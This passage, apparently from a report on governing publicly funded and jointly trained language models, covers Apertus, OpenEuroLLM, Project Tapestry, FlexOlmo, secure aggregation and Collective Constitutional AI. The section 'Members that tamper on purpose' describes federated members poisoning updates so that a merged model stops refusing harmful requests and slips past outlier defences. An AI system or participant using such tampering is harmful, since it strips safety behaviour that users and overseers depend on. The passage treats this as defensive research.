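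Apertus's performance has been less impressive. Some early users called the model "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that works with Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. In the project's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored well below other downloadable models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. These results are credible because the developers would have preferred better ones.

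Version 1.5, which the team released on 24 July 2026, narrowed the gap. It handles images and audio, reasons better and follows instructions more reliably. Jaggi said it incorporates feedback on the first release, so outsiders had some influence, though the team chose which complaints to act on. Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested both versions in a search tool for citizens, found that 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. It still fell short on Liip's most important test, whether the sources supported every part of an answer, and by September Liip had not used Apertus in any client project. Artificialy, which does use it for clients, often prefers it for translation but finds it weaker than other downloadable models at multi-step tasks.

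Apertus's developers had less computing power than the leading companies and excluded data that some of those companies use. A private company with the same limits might have done no better, so the performance gap doesn't show that public control makes models worse. The two universities kept the model going after its first release, which many research projects fail to do, and they plan version 2.0 for 2027.

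One of Liip's tests also shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The search tool gave an inaccurate figure for Zurich's population, but Apertus was only partly at fault, because the software that finds relevant documents had not picked the most recent source. A citizen who got the wrong answer would not have seen how it was produced.

### Twenty partners in OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, aims to build open models for all official EU languages. Charles University in Prague, the coordinator, lists 20 partners: 11 universities and research organisations, five companies and four public supercomputing centres. The project's budget is €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The EU contributes €20.65 million of this, about 55%, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform. The partners have to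 find the rest, partly from national governments. The Czech education ministry pays Charles University's share.

The partners divide the work by specialism.

| Job | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Coordination | Jan Hajič, Charles University |
| Co-leadership | Peter Sarlin, AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chip maker AMD |
| Technical direction | Sampo Pyysalo, University of Turku |
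| Evaluation | ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
| Community work and outside advisers | Tübingen AI Center |

Putting one partner in charge of evaluation avoids the free-rider problem. In the presentation *OpenEuroLLM*, Hajič (2025) said that the project would release models based on evaluation results. If a bad result could stop a release, the Tübingen institute, as the partner in charge of evaluation, would have influence over safety.

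Outside experts have less power. They sit on an Open Strategic Partnership Board of open-source developers, legal experts and others, some from outside Europe. Ramírez Sánchez (2025) writes in *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* that the project set up the board "to ensure" that its models are fully open and adaptable. Hajič describes the board's role as advisory, however, so it can recommend openness but not enforce it. The partners are entitled to 30 days' notice before anyone publishes project results.

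The timetable limits the board further. In *OELLM's Deliverables*, OpenEuroLLM schedules a written report on the board's advice and the community's feedback for 31 January 2028, the same day the final models are due. The board can advise the developers before then, but if they ignore a warning, readers of the report will learn of it too late to affect those models.

That date is also the last day of the three-year project. None of the 11 scheduled outputs is a plan for maintaining the models afterwards. The partners will probably keep working with the models, since many of the partners are permanent institutions, but without a new agreement no one will be responsible for repairing a fault that appears in February 2028.

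Computing power has been the other difficulty. In December 2025 the project secured more than 10 million GPU hours across four European public supercomputers, which OpenEuroLLM (2025) describes as the first such strategic allocation for an AI project. Three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still called computing for the final models a significant challenge. He also called building a model within a large consortium "a challenging task" and thanked "especially the core partners" for the first year's results. A small group of core partners appears to do much of the work, as Hansmann's theory would predict for a group that mixes companies, universities and computing centres.

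### Prelude 9B

The consortium released its first official model on 2 December 2026, four months behind schedule, though the developers had already published unfinished versions during training. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes a model with about nine billion parameters. The team trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 processors of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy.

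English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training data, leaving 20% for all other languages. Apertus, by comparison, gave about 40% to languages other than English. Developers have far more good text in English, and a model can apply some of what it learns from that text to other languages. But in a project meant to serve every official EU language, setting each language's share is as political a decision as choosing the merging rule in a hospital consortium, because Maltese and English speakers would have reason to choose different shares.

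The partners also adopted some of other developers' decisions. Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its data include Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the American chip maker Nvidia. Reusing good public work saves money, but it also means that Nvidia's staff, rather than the consortium, decided which web pages were good enough for that part of the data.

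Anyone can download Prelude 9B's weights, code, training logs and most of its data under a permissive licence. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out that researchers can pick an earlier version of the weights and look up what was happening in training at that point. The data for the final phase aren't available yet. Developers often save their best material for this phase, so outsiders can't fully explain the finished model's behaviour until the consortium publishes the data.

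Prelude only continues text. It has had no safety training and doesn't refuse requests, and OpenEuroLLM advises against using it as a chatbot without further work. The consortium promised an instruction-following version within weeks.

As coordinator, Charles University would probably have the AI Act's duties for Prelude. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing involved:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

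Training Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations, enough for it to count as a general-purpose model but far below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The larger Apertus model, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴, is also below the threshold. Both projects therefore have only the lighter duties, unless the Commission decides that one of the models poses a systemic risk for other reasons.

The same rule of thumb suggests that little legal responsibility passes to those who adapt Apertus. It puts the threshold in the Commission's one-third test at 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger model, nearly four times what OpenEuroLLM used for the whole of Prelude. Few if any of the 100 or more derivatives of Apertus are likely to come close.

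### Current AI and the Public AI service

Most people can't run a large language model on their own computer. They need another organisation to run it as a service, and that organisation makes decisions of its own.

Current AI is a non-profit that started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports commitments of more than $400 million towards a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Chief executive Ayah Bdeir stresses that the backers are "funders" who expect no financial return. That removes one motive to exploit users, but Current AI still needs about $2.1 billion more and has to stay on good terms with potential funders.

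Current AI's first product is Alpha Chat, a trial chatbot that runs on Apertus. Current AI and open-source contributors built it in seven weeks as part of AI Potluck, a year-long project to assemble an AI product entirely from open-source parts. The chatbot doesn't pretend to be a person, shows users how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete all their data with one click. Current AI chose these features, which directly affect users in ways the Apertus developers never had to consider.

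AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* uses "owned" loosely. Anyone can copy Alpha Chat's open-source parts, but copying them doesn't come with a vote, unlike membership in READ-COOP.

Responsibility for running the chatbot is clearer. EPFL states that Current AI and its partners operate Alpha Chat and that EPFL doesn't manage its deployment or its users' data, so a user with a complaint knows whom to approach. But if the fault is in the weights, Current AI has to add a safeguard around the model, retrain it or persuade the Swiss team to fix it.

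Public AI, a separate non-profit, runs a website where people can use Apertus and other publicly funded models. The website launched on the same day as Apertus in September 2025 and now offers Apertus 1.5. Public AI's partners include public computing centres in Germany and Australia, Amazon Web Services, and Intel. Private companies can therefore help keep a public model available, and the service would have to replace them if they withdrew.

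Public AI invites anyone to send improvements to its software. A volunteer could fix the website's search function, and the change would go live if the maintainers accepted it. The models behind the website have no comparable procedure, because changing the weights requires training and affects every answer in ways a reviewer can't check line by line.

### What outsiders can change in Apertus

| Part of the project | What outsiders can inspect | What they can change |
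|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources and the scripts that prepare them | Website owners could opt out until January 2025 |
| Weights | Final and intermediate versions | Their own copies, but not the official version |
| Next release | The published plans | Nothing directly, though they can send feedback |
| Leadership | Names and roles | Nothing |

The right to alter a copy is valuable even when there is no dispute. AI Singapore used it to make a model better suited to its region, without needing permission. The original developers also face some pressure because users could leave with a copy. READ-COOP avoids this pressure by keeping its weights on its own servers.

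Copying an open model helps mainly those with engineers and computing power. Suppose Ticino's migration office uses Apertus to translate a document, and an error in the translation harms an applicant. She could download all of Apertus and even find the cause of the error, but correcting her copy would not change the office's. She would have to complain to the canton, which could switch to another model or ask the developers for help.

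The ethicist Ning Wang of the University of Zurich makes a similar distinction in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*. She welcomes the publication of Apertus's code and data because researchers and journalists can examine the choices behind the model. But she argues that transparency can expose disputes, such as which languages get priority, without settling them. She wants people from under-represented groups present when developers make trade-offs, and she suggests independent review boards and other ways to challenge a decision without penalty. She warns that each adaptation of the model can move it further from its original values.

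Her proposals would bring Apertus closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, especially if a review board could demand an answer. She doesn't specify who would choose the board's members or whether it could stop a release. Without that power, it might end up like OpenEuroLLM's advisory board.

### Answering through parliament

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that ETH Zurich and EPFL are already public bodies. The Swiss parliament approves their funding, and the government sets their strategic goals and appoints the ETH Board, which supervises them. Voters who dislike how the universities spend public money can elect different politicians. The European Commission can reduce OpenEuroLLM's grant if the project fails to deliver what it promised.

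Another argument for this model is that few voters have the expertise to form a view on how to filter 15 trillion tokens. Those who turned up to vote might also not represent the rest. Even at READ-COOP, most members took no part in the 2025 annual meeting.

Distance from politics can also protect a model from interference. A minister with direct control over a national language model might be tempted to change what it says about the government. Universities with academic freedom are better placed to refuse such changes. Anyone who wants more democratic control therefore has to explain how to give it to the public without giving it to the party in power.

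Critics can reply that the chain is too long to carry a complaint about a particular fault. A Swiss voter's objection would have to pass through parliament, the government, the ETH Board and the universities before it reached the steering committee. Control over funding is also poorly suited to correcting such faults. The 20 million francs for the Swiss AI Initiative is less than 1% of what the federal government gives the ETH Domain in a year, and parliament is unlikely to reopen that budget over a fault such as poor answers from Apertus in Romansh.

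Many of the people affected are outside the chain because they don't vote in Switzerland. They include users of the Singaporean derivative and many of the people whose documents pass through Ticino's migration office.

The critics are right about individual faults, but the defenders have a good case on spending and overall direction. Parliament can ask whether Switzerland needs its own model and whether Apertus should get so many hours on Alps, but it lacks the time and knowledge to decide whether the next version is safe. Public criticism has so far worked faster than any formal channel. The developers heard complaints within weeks of the launch and released an improved version within 11 months. But they were free to ignore the complaints, and people with less visible problems may get no attention.

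### An Airbus for AI

Governments pay for several overlapping models. The EU alone has supported both OpenEuroLLM and the separate, similarly named EuroLLM. *An Airbus for AI*, which Public AI featured in September 2025, proposes combining such efforts in a new laboratory that could compete with the leading companies. The laboratory would draw on existing national laboratories and "national champions", the large companies that governments favour in an industry. In 1970, European governments began to combine the work of their national aircraft manufacturers in a similar way to compete with Boeing.

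The main argument for wealthy countries building a model together is that public projects have far less money than private companies. OpenEuroLLM's total budget is about one five-hundredth of what OpenAI had raised by 2024. No single project of this kind can afford to build a leading model, but a group of wealthy countries could. They would also share the cost of testing and could attract engineers who now go to private companies.

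Money is also the first obstacle. Merging today's projects would save some duplicated work but wouldn't raise billions, so governments would have to find new funds. Unlike Airbus, which sells its aircraft, a laboratory that gave its models away would need public support every year. Each country would be tempted to let the others pay, since it could download the models anyway.

Shared production can also cause expensive mistakes. The A380 airliner fell about two years behind schedule, partly because German and French teams had used incompatible versions of their design software, so the wiring didn't fit. Such a delay is harder for AI developers to absorb. Magnolfi calls a two-year gap "enormous" in a field that advances every three months.

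Some people involved in public models don't share the proposal's aim. Schlag says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about offering something trustworthy to build on. Public projects with this goal can cooperate on single tasks without merging. For example, OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM are working together on OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025), which uses 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo to create synthetic training text for European languages. Joint efforts of this kind are cheaper than merging and easier to leave, but they won't produce a model that rivals the best private ones.

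The European Commission has nevertheless selected the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. The consortium is closer to the Airbus idea than anything before it, although a single company leads it.

A joint laboratory would be less directly accountable to any one parliament than ETH Zurich is, and ministers from several countries could blame each other for a bad decision. Airbus avoids much of this problem on safety because it can't certify its own aircraft. An aviation authority has to approve each new type before it carries passengers, and can ground it afterwards. Governments that wanted to copy Airbus would need to set up an equally independent body with the power to refuse a model's release. They would also need to decide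 who could order the services running the model to withdraw it.

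## Experiments in training one model across many organisations

A joint European laboratory would bring its partners' engineers and money under one management. Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's training consortium, is testing whether institutions can build a large language model together while each keeps its own data, computers and staff. Whether they can depends on which kinds of control over updates are technically possible, and on how much those controls reduce accuracy or privacy or increase the computing needed.

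### One base model and many nodes

Tapestry calls its method consortium training. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) describes a central node that trains the model and coordinates tens of large participants, such as national research centres. The rounds resemble federated averaging, but each participant trains for hundreds or thousands of steps (small adjustments to the weights) before returning the difference between its version and the base. The central node then merges these differences into a new base.

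Suppose one weight in the base is 2.0, and two participants return differences of +0.4 and −0.1. With equal shares, the new value is

2.0 + (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 2.15

In a reference document, Tapestry (2026) accepts that the project's novelty lies in who takes part and how they govern it, not in the algorithm. Tapestry also says that participants in ordinary federated learning have no say in the system's design. MELLODDY is a counterexample, since the participating drug companies had to approve the coordinator's code.

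Merging updates infrequently lets participants use the public internet instead of the very fast connections inside a data centre. Tapestry expects this to protect privacy too, because an update that combines thousands of training steps carries only a faint trace of any one example. But a faint trace can still matter, and Wampler lists memorisation of private data among the project's hard problems in the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*.

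### The September 2026 trial

The consortium finished its first trial, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. It ran two small tests across four sites: BharatGen (an Indian programme that builds language models), Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged model weights, and all training data stayed where it was.

The AI Alliance reports that merging half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. According to a comment on *INTELLECT-1 Release*, an older experiment that used a different measure found that a model with 1.1 billion parameters, merging every 125 steps, needed 20% more computing to match one trained in a single cluster.

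Deciding how often to merge therefore involves members' interests as well as engineering. A university with a slow connection would prefer to exchange updates rarely, while a national computing centre might want to do so constantly. Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* lists "who decides the cadence" among its open questions.

Unequal equipment also affected how much the sites learned from each other. The Indian site had more processors and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its peer's updates. If a fast site needs ten hours to train on its data and a slow one sends an update every four hours, the fast site will receive two updates before it finishes, whatever voting rights the slow site has. Making the fast site wait would give its partner more influence but leave expensive processors idle.

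When one site's connection broke, the other went on training from the latest update it had, and neither waited beyond a set limit. This protects each member from its partner's technical problems, but it probably also helped the Indian site move on without its slower peer.

These findings are fairly credible because the AI Alliance published results that were inconvenient for a project built on cooperation between unequal partners. However, the trial tested the network rather than the governance. All the participants wanted it to succeed, and a lost connection is much easier to handle than a member that disputes the merging rule or deliberately sends a bad update.

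Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026, was meant to expand training from two nodes to many and determine how often sites with very different computers should merge their models. At the end of November, the project's main page still listed it as the next test and gave no results. The roadmap calls for a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a leading model from summer 2027, if there is enough money, data and computing power. Experience with smaller models is encouraging. In October 2024, Flower Labs, a company now in the consortium, used federated training to build a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch (Flower Labs, 2025).

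### What software can protect

When the AI Alliance launched Tapestry, it promised members a form of sovereignty that the project's software would enforce, so that it was "not dependent on policy or goodwill". The Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, on a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026, quotes Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic as saying that members shouldn't take part and then have things "yanked" from them because a partner has changed its strategy.

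At the same meeting, Wampler, who helps lead the architecture, said he wanted people to be able to review and audit contributions. He also asked for a history of every version, a way to roll back a single update, and review rights like those of the maintainers who approve changes to open-source software. The AI Alliance concluded from his talk that algorithmic safeguards alone are not enough.

| Risk to a member | What the design can do | What people still have to settle |
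|---|---|---|
| The coordinator wants its raw data | Keep training on the member's own machines | How much an update may reveal about the data |
| A partner leaves or changes its terms | Let the member keep its latest copy | Whether it will receive later versions |
| Another member dominates the base model | Cap each member's influence | The size of the cap and who can change it |
| A faulty update enters the base model | Store earlier versions and separate updates | Who declares it faulty and who pays for retraining |

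The launch promise is strongest for what members hold themselves, because no partner can delete a copy of the weights from a member's own computer, whatever happens to the consortium. It is weakest for the shared base model, because whoever controls the code can change the cap on members' influence. A member that distrusts the coordinator therefore needs a say over the software, as MELLODDY's companies had, and needs an agreement to secure it.

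Rollback shows why carrying out Wampler's list also takes human judgement. Storing the updates is affordable. One update to a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred rounds with ten members would take around 140 terabytes. But a fault discovered 20 rounds later will have spread into the other members' updates, just as a departed member's influence does. Someone has to decide whether to subtract the original update anyway, go back 20 rounds or leave the model alone, and members that contributed good work in the meantime may disagree.

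Reviewers have to merge an update into a test copy of the model and compare the results, because they can't read it line by line like a change to a program. The quality of the review therefore depends on the tests.

### Giving each member a removable part

A member that leaves Tapestry keeps its data, but its influence stays in the base model. FlexOlmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps each contributor's influence in a separate part. It adapts a common design called a mixture of experts (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). In this design, a small component called a router chooses which of several alternative sections, called experts, to use for each token.

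A data owner contributes to FlexOlmo as follows:

1. It downloads a public model, which Ai2 trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. It adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one.
3. It trains only this new expert, along with an entry for it in the router, on its own data. The rest of the model stays fixed.
4. It hands over the trained expert and the router entry but keeps the data.

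Ai2 can then combine the experts in one model without training them together. They are compatible because each was trained to work with the same unchanging public model. No expert was trained on another owner's data, so deleting an expert and its router entry removes its owner's contribution.

Shi and colleagues measured the price of this separation with a public model and three added experts, for maths, code and educational text.

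| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained on pooled data, with equal computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained on pooled data, with all the data and twice the computing | 51.5 |

Training on all the pooled data produced a better model than FlexOlmo, but only with twice as much computing. With equal computing, FlexOlmo performed slightly better. But a version of FlexOlmo with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computing to produce answers as an ordinary model built from the same starting point.

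The full model, which has seven added experts, scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is an increase of about 24%, though the paper's abstract gives an average relative improvement of 41%. Maths and code account for roughly half of the gain in points.

To test withdrawal, the researchers removed the expert trained on news. The model got worse at writing news articles but performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks. News was an easy expert to lose, because the public model already scored 76.0 on that test and the full model only 80.7. Losing the maths expert would probably do much more harm, because the maths score rose from 8.2 in the public model to 48.5 in the full model, and none of the other experts scored above 16 on its own. An owner of good maths data could therefore withdraw with little effect on unrelated tasks but seriously weaken the model's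 maths, which gives it a strong bargaining position, while the owner of the news data would have little bargaining power.

The separation isn't perfect in the best-performing version. After combining the experts, the researchers adjusted the router using public text that resembled each owner's data. All the experts were in place during this step, so if one is later removed, it may still slightly influence the remaining router entries. Skipping the step lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, a small loss for a consortium that wants a strict exit rule.

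A technical exit also works only if someone carries it out. Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights, so a publisher that withdrew its expert could ask Ai2 to delete it from the official version but couldn't delete it from anyone else's copy. An exit clause would have to specify who removes the expert, how quickly, and whether the consortium may release it to the public at all.

Removable parts could also help with accountability. If a model with seven added experts gives a dangerous answer, an investigator can switch off each expert in turn and see whether the answer changes. This would often show which expert's owner to question, but it would fail if the fault lay in the router or in the interaction between two experts.

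The same approach may work for dangerous subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests whether developers can move hazardous knowledge into experts they can then delete. Across six comparisons, deletion lowered scores on the target subject by 11 to 39 percentage points and other scores by no more than 3.4. But some models still scored as high as 55% on the target subject, so deletion didn't reliably remove the knowledge.

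### What an expert can reveal

An owner that shares an expert instead of its data can still reveal some of that data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 documents from the maths data and tried to make it reproduce the rest. They succeeded for 0.7% of the documents. The rate for the public model, which was not trained on the maths data, was 0.1%, probably because some texts are easy to predict. The rate for a separate model trained only on the maths data was 1.6%.

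Shi and colleagues consider these rates likely upper limits, since the maths dataset was the smallest and the model trained on it three times. A publisher might accept such a leak, but a hospital with 100,000 patient records might not, because 0.7% of them is 700. However, an attacker would first need to know how each record begins. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the weights. Each owner can decide separately whether to use it.

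*MetaMoE* (2026) criticises another part of FlexOlmo's design, the router entry for each owner. This entry starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, which could reveal what the private data are about. The risk is greater when there are few documents, because each has a larger effect on the average. *MetaMoE* proposes mixing in public data to obscure the average. This is a reasonable precaution, but *MetaMoE* presents a rival method and somewhat overstates the leak. FlexOlmo's owners train the entry further before sharing it, so others don't receive the exact average.

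The tests also involved no real data owners, which limits what they show about governance. Shi and colleagues assembled all seven datasets themselves to imitate private data, so no owner had to decide whether to join, and none demanded its expert back. Danish Foundation Models, a national project for the Danish language, may provide a more realistic trial. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project based its design on FlexOlmo, and researchers at the University of Southern Denmark then shrank most of the experts so that the model can run on consumer hardware. Smaller experts would make it easier for a library or a municipality to contribute one.

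### Hiding updates from the coordinator

Unlike FlexOlmo, which keeps contributions separate, secure aggregation deliberately makes them impossible to distinguish. The coordinator can add up the updates without seeing any individual one.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to combine the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair first agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 5, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 2.

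| Hospital | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 and +3 | 12 |
| B | 7 | −5 and +2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −3 and −2 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator receives 12, 4 and −4. The masks cancel out when these are added, so the coordinator gets the correct total of 12 and an average of 4 but can't tell that B's value was 7. Real systems repeat this for every weight, using very large random masks that reveal nothing about the true value.

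If B loses its connection after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the coordinator gets 12 − 4 = 8 from the other two instead of the correct 5. Practical systems prepare for this by giving every member pieces of the others' secrets. If enough members remain, they can reconstruct B's masks and cancel them.

Secure aggregation protects members poorly in small groups. If A and C share their values with each other, they can subtract them from the total and find that B's was 7. With only two members, each can always work out the other's value from the total, so the technique would not have kept two sites like those in Tapestry's trial from learning each other's values.

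Secure aggregation also makes faults harder to investigate. If a software error makes C submit 100 instead of 1, C sends 95 after masking, the total becomes 111 and the average jumps from 4 to 37. The coordinator can see that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it, because masking makes even normal values look random. The median and other rules that limit the effect of extreme updates normally require the coordinator to compare individual values, which secure aggregation prevents.

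Tapestry will have to resolve this conflict in its own plans. The AI Alliance makes its security group responsible for both secure aggregation and studying what information updates leak, while Wampler wants to be able to roll back individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator receives only the total of the members' updates, so it can undo a whole round but can't remove one member's contribution.

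Cryptographers have designed partial solutions that let a member prove a hidden value lies within an agreed range. If that range were −10 to 10, C's software couldn't have submitted 100. The proof takes extra computing and can't show that a value within the range is genuine.

Members could also keep their masks under seal and open them to an independent auditor after an incident. The auditor would take C's transmitted 95, remove the masks of −3 and −2, and recover the faulty 100. This would keep everyday updates private while allowing an investigation, but the charter would have to name the auditor, define an incident and require members to keep the records.

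A simpler option is to hide the updates but share the test scores. In the brain-tumour study, low scores at Site 48 pointed to its faulty labels without anyone having to examine the weights. But a hospital could report false scores to conceal a problem, so this works best when members' mistakes are honest.

### Members that tamper on purpose

Some members may be dishonest. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*. In their experiments, several parties jointly tuned a language model to follow instructions, and some of them tried to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one case the rate of safe answers fell by 70%.

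Existing defences restored at most four percentage points. Most of them look for updates that stand out, and the harmful ones didn't stand out enough. Careful training by the honest parties did not protect the merged model, which makes this a severe form of the weakest-member problem.

A new defence, in which the coordinator gave the merged model further safety training, worked much better and restored up to 69 points. The coordinator doesn't need to see individual updates, so the defence could be used alongside secure aggregation. But it doesn't identify the culprit, who can try again in the next round. It also lets the coordinator change the model after the members have finished contributing, so they would have to trust the coordinator's choice of safety examples or approve the examples beforehand.

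These experiments used 2024 models in a laboratory, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The results are still good evidence against relying on the merging rule to keep a jointly tuned model safe. A consortium also needs someone to test whether each merged version still refuses harmful requests, even when its accuracy looks normal.

### Networks that anyone can join

Hospitals and national laboratories know who their partners are, but some projects aim to train models on computers that belong to strangers. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, took a step towards this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters. The training used a trillion tokens and took place across five countries and three continents, with up to 112 processors running at a time, compared with up to 4,096 for Apertus.

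Training over long distances wasted surprisingly little computing power. Prime Intellect reports 83% utilisation across continents and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reports that the company next aims to build a system that would let anyone contribute computing power securely.

Another network has since trained a much larger model with open participation. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, which strangers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. When the developers published their report in March 2026, it was the largest training run of its kind. Using the same rule of thumb as for Prelude and Apertus, the run took

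6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is slightly less than OpenEuroLLM used for its nine-billion-parameter Prelude, and about a thirteenth of the amount used for the larger Apertus model. Open networks can thus build models with as many parameters as public projects do, but they still train them on far less text.

Participation in these networks is open, but contributors only supply processors, while the organisers choose the model's design, its training data and the rules for accepting updates. A contributor who dislikes the choice of data can only withdraw its processors.

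Because the networks can't trust strangers, they check each contribution individually, which is an advantage over a consortium that hides its updates. Covenant's system estimates how much each update improves the model's text prediction, and uses this to decide which updates to merge and whom to reward. This discourages people from sending random numbers to collect a payment. It protects much less well against deliberate tampering, because an update can improve the prediction of ordinary text and also make the model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

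## Experiments in letting the public or members set a model's values

Contributors to Covenant's network supply computing power but have no say in how the finished model behaves. Other projects have asked people who contribute neither processors nor data which principles a model should follow. Their answers can't enter the weights directly, so someone has to select and edit them and turn them into a training signal. Whoever does this has some power over the result.

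### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance it by race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

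Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in a modified version of Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, although the paper gives an average of 34.

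Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but they also removed some serious proposals, without putting the decision to a vote, because they thought this kind of training couldn't achieve them. One such proposal was that the AI should report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

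score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 800 members, 95% of whom agree with a statement, and group B has 200, of whom 40% agree. Overall support is 84%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group.

This rule protects a minority from principles it dislikes but doesn't help it add any of its own. In the earlier example from social choice theory, 60 members approved one list of ten principles and 40 approved another, and a proportional rule selected four principles from the minority's list. Under group-aware consensus, every principle on both lists would score zero.

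The researchers chose the cut-off themselves, taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution so that the two texts would be comparable in training. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

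Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train one model on the public's constitution and another on its own "standard" constitution. In this method, the model first learns from answers that an AI has revised to fit the principles. An AI then picks which of two new answers better fits a principle, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one picked. The two models had the same data, settings and random seeds, so any differences should come from the constitutions.

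### What the public's text changed

| Test | Public's constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias, on nine dimensions such as age and disability | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

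Raters found the standard model slightly more harmless than the other model, and the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. The gap was 22 points, which on the scale used means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues are therefore nearly right to summarise the two models as equivalent apart from bias.

The political result looks odd because a representative sample of Americans had produced a model that was less like Americans. This is probably because the public's constitution emphasised impartiality, so the model declined more often to give a political opinion. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so resemblance is a poor test of whether it respects their wishes. The same emphasis made the model more forthcoming on factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was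 fake, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

The drop in bias is good evidence that changing the text changed the model, but not that the public had to write the text. If an Anthropic employee had written the same list alone, the model would have been the same. Public authorship might still make the principles more legitimate, or produce ideas that staff would have missed. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, and the public's version had more emphasis on accessibility for people with disabilities, which may explain why bias related to disability fell most.

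Theories of collective control predicted, among other things, that real influence would give participants a model they prefer. The experiment didn't test this, because paid raters, rather than the people who had written the principles, compared the models. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although participants might have had strong views about which should take priority.

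Anthropic had not committed to using the result in its products. In March 2024 it adopted one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, for its commercial Claude 3 models.

### Residents approve a Swiss charter

The developers of Apertus, Switzerland's public language model, wrote its principles themselves and then asked residents whether they agreed. These principles, called the Swiss AI Charter, consist of 11 articles divided into 68 clauses and draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus.

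Much of it would suit any chatbot, such as the requirements that answers be accurate and clear and that the AI refuse harmful requests. Other clauses are more political. Under Article 7, the AI should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". A person campaigning for a national health service or rapid cuts in emissions could reasonably object.

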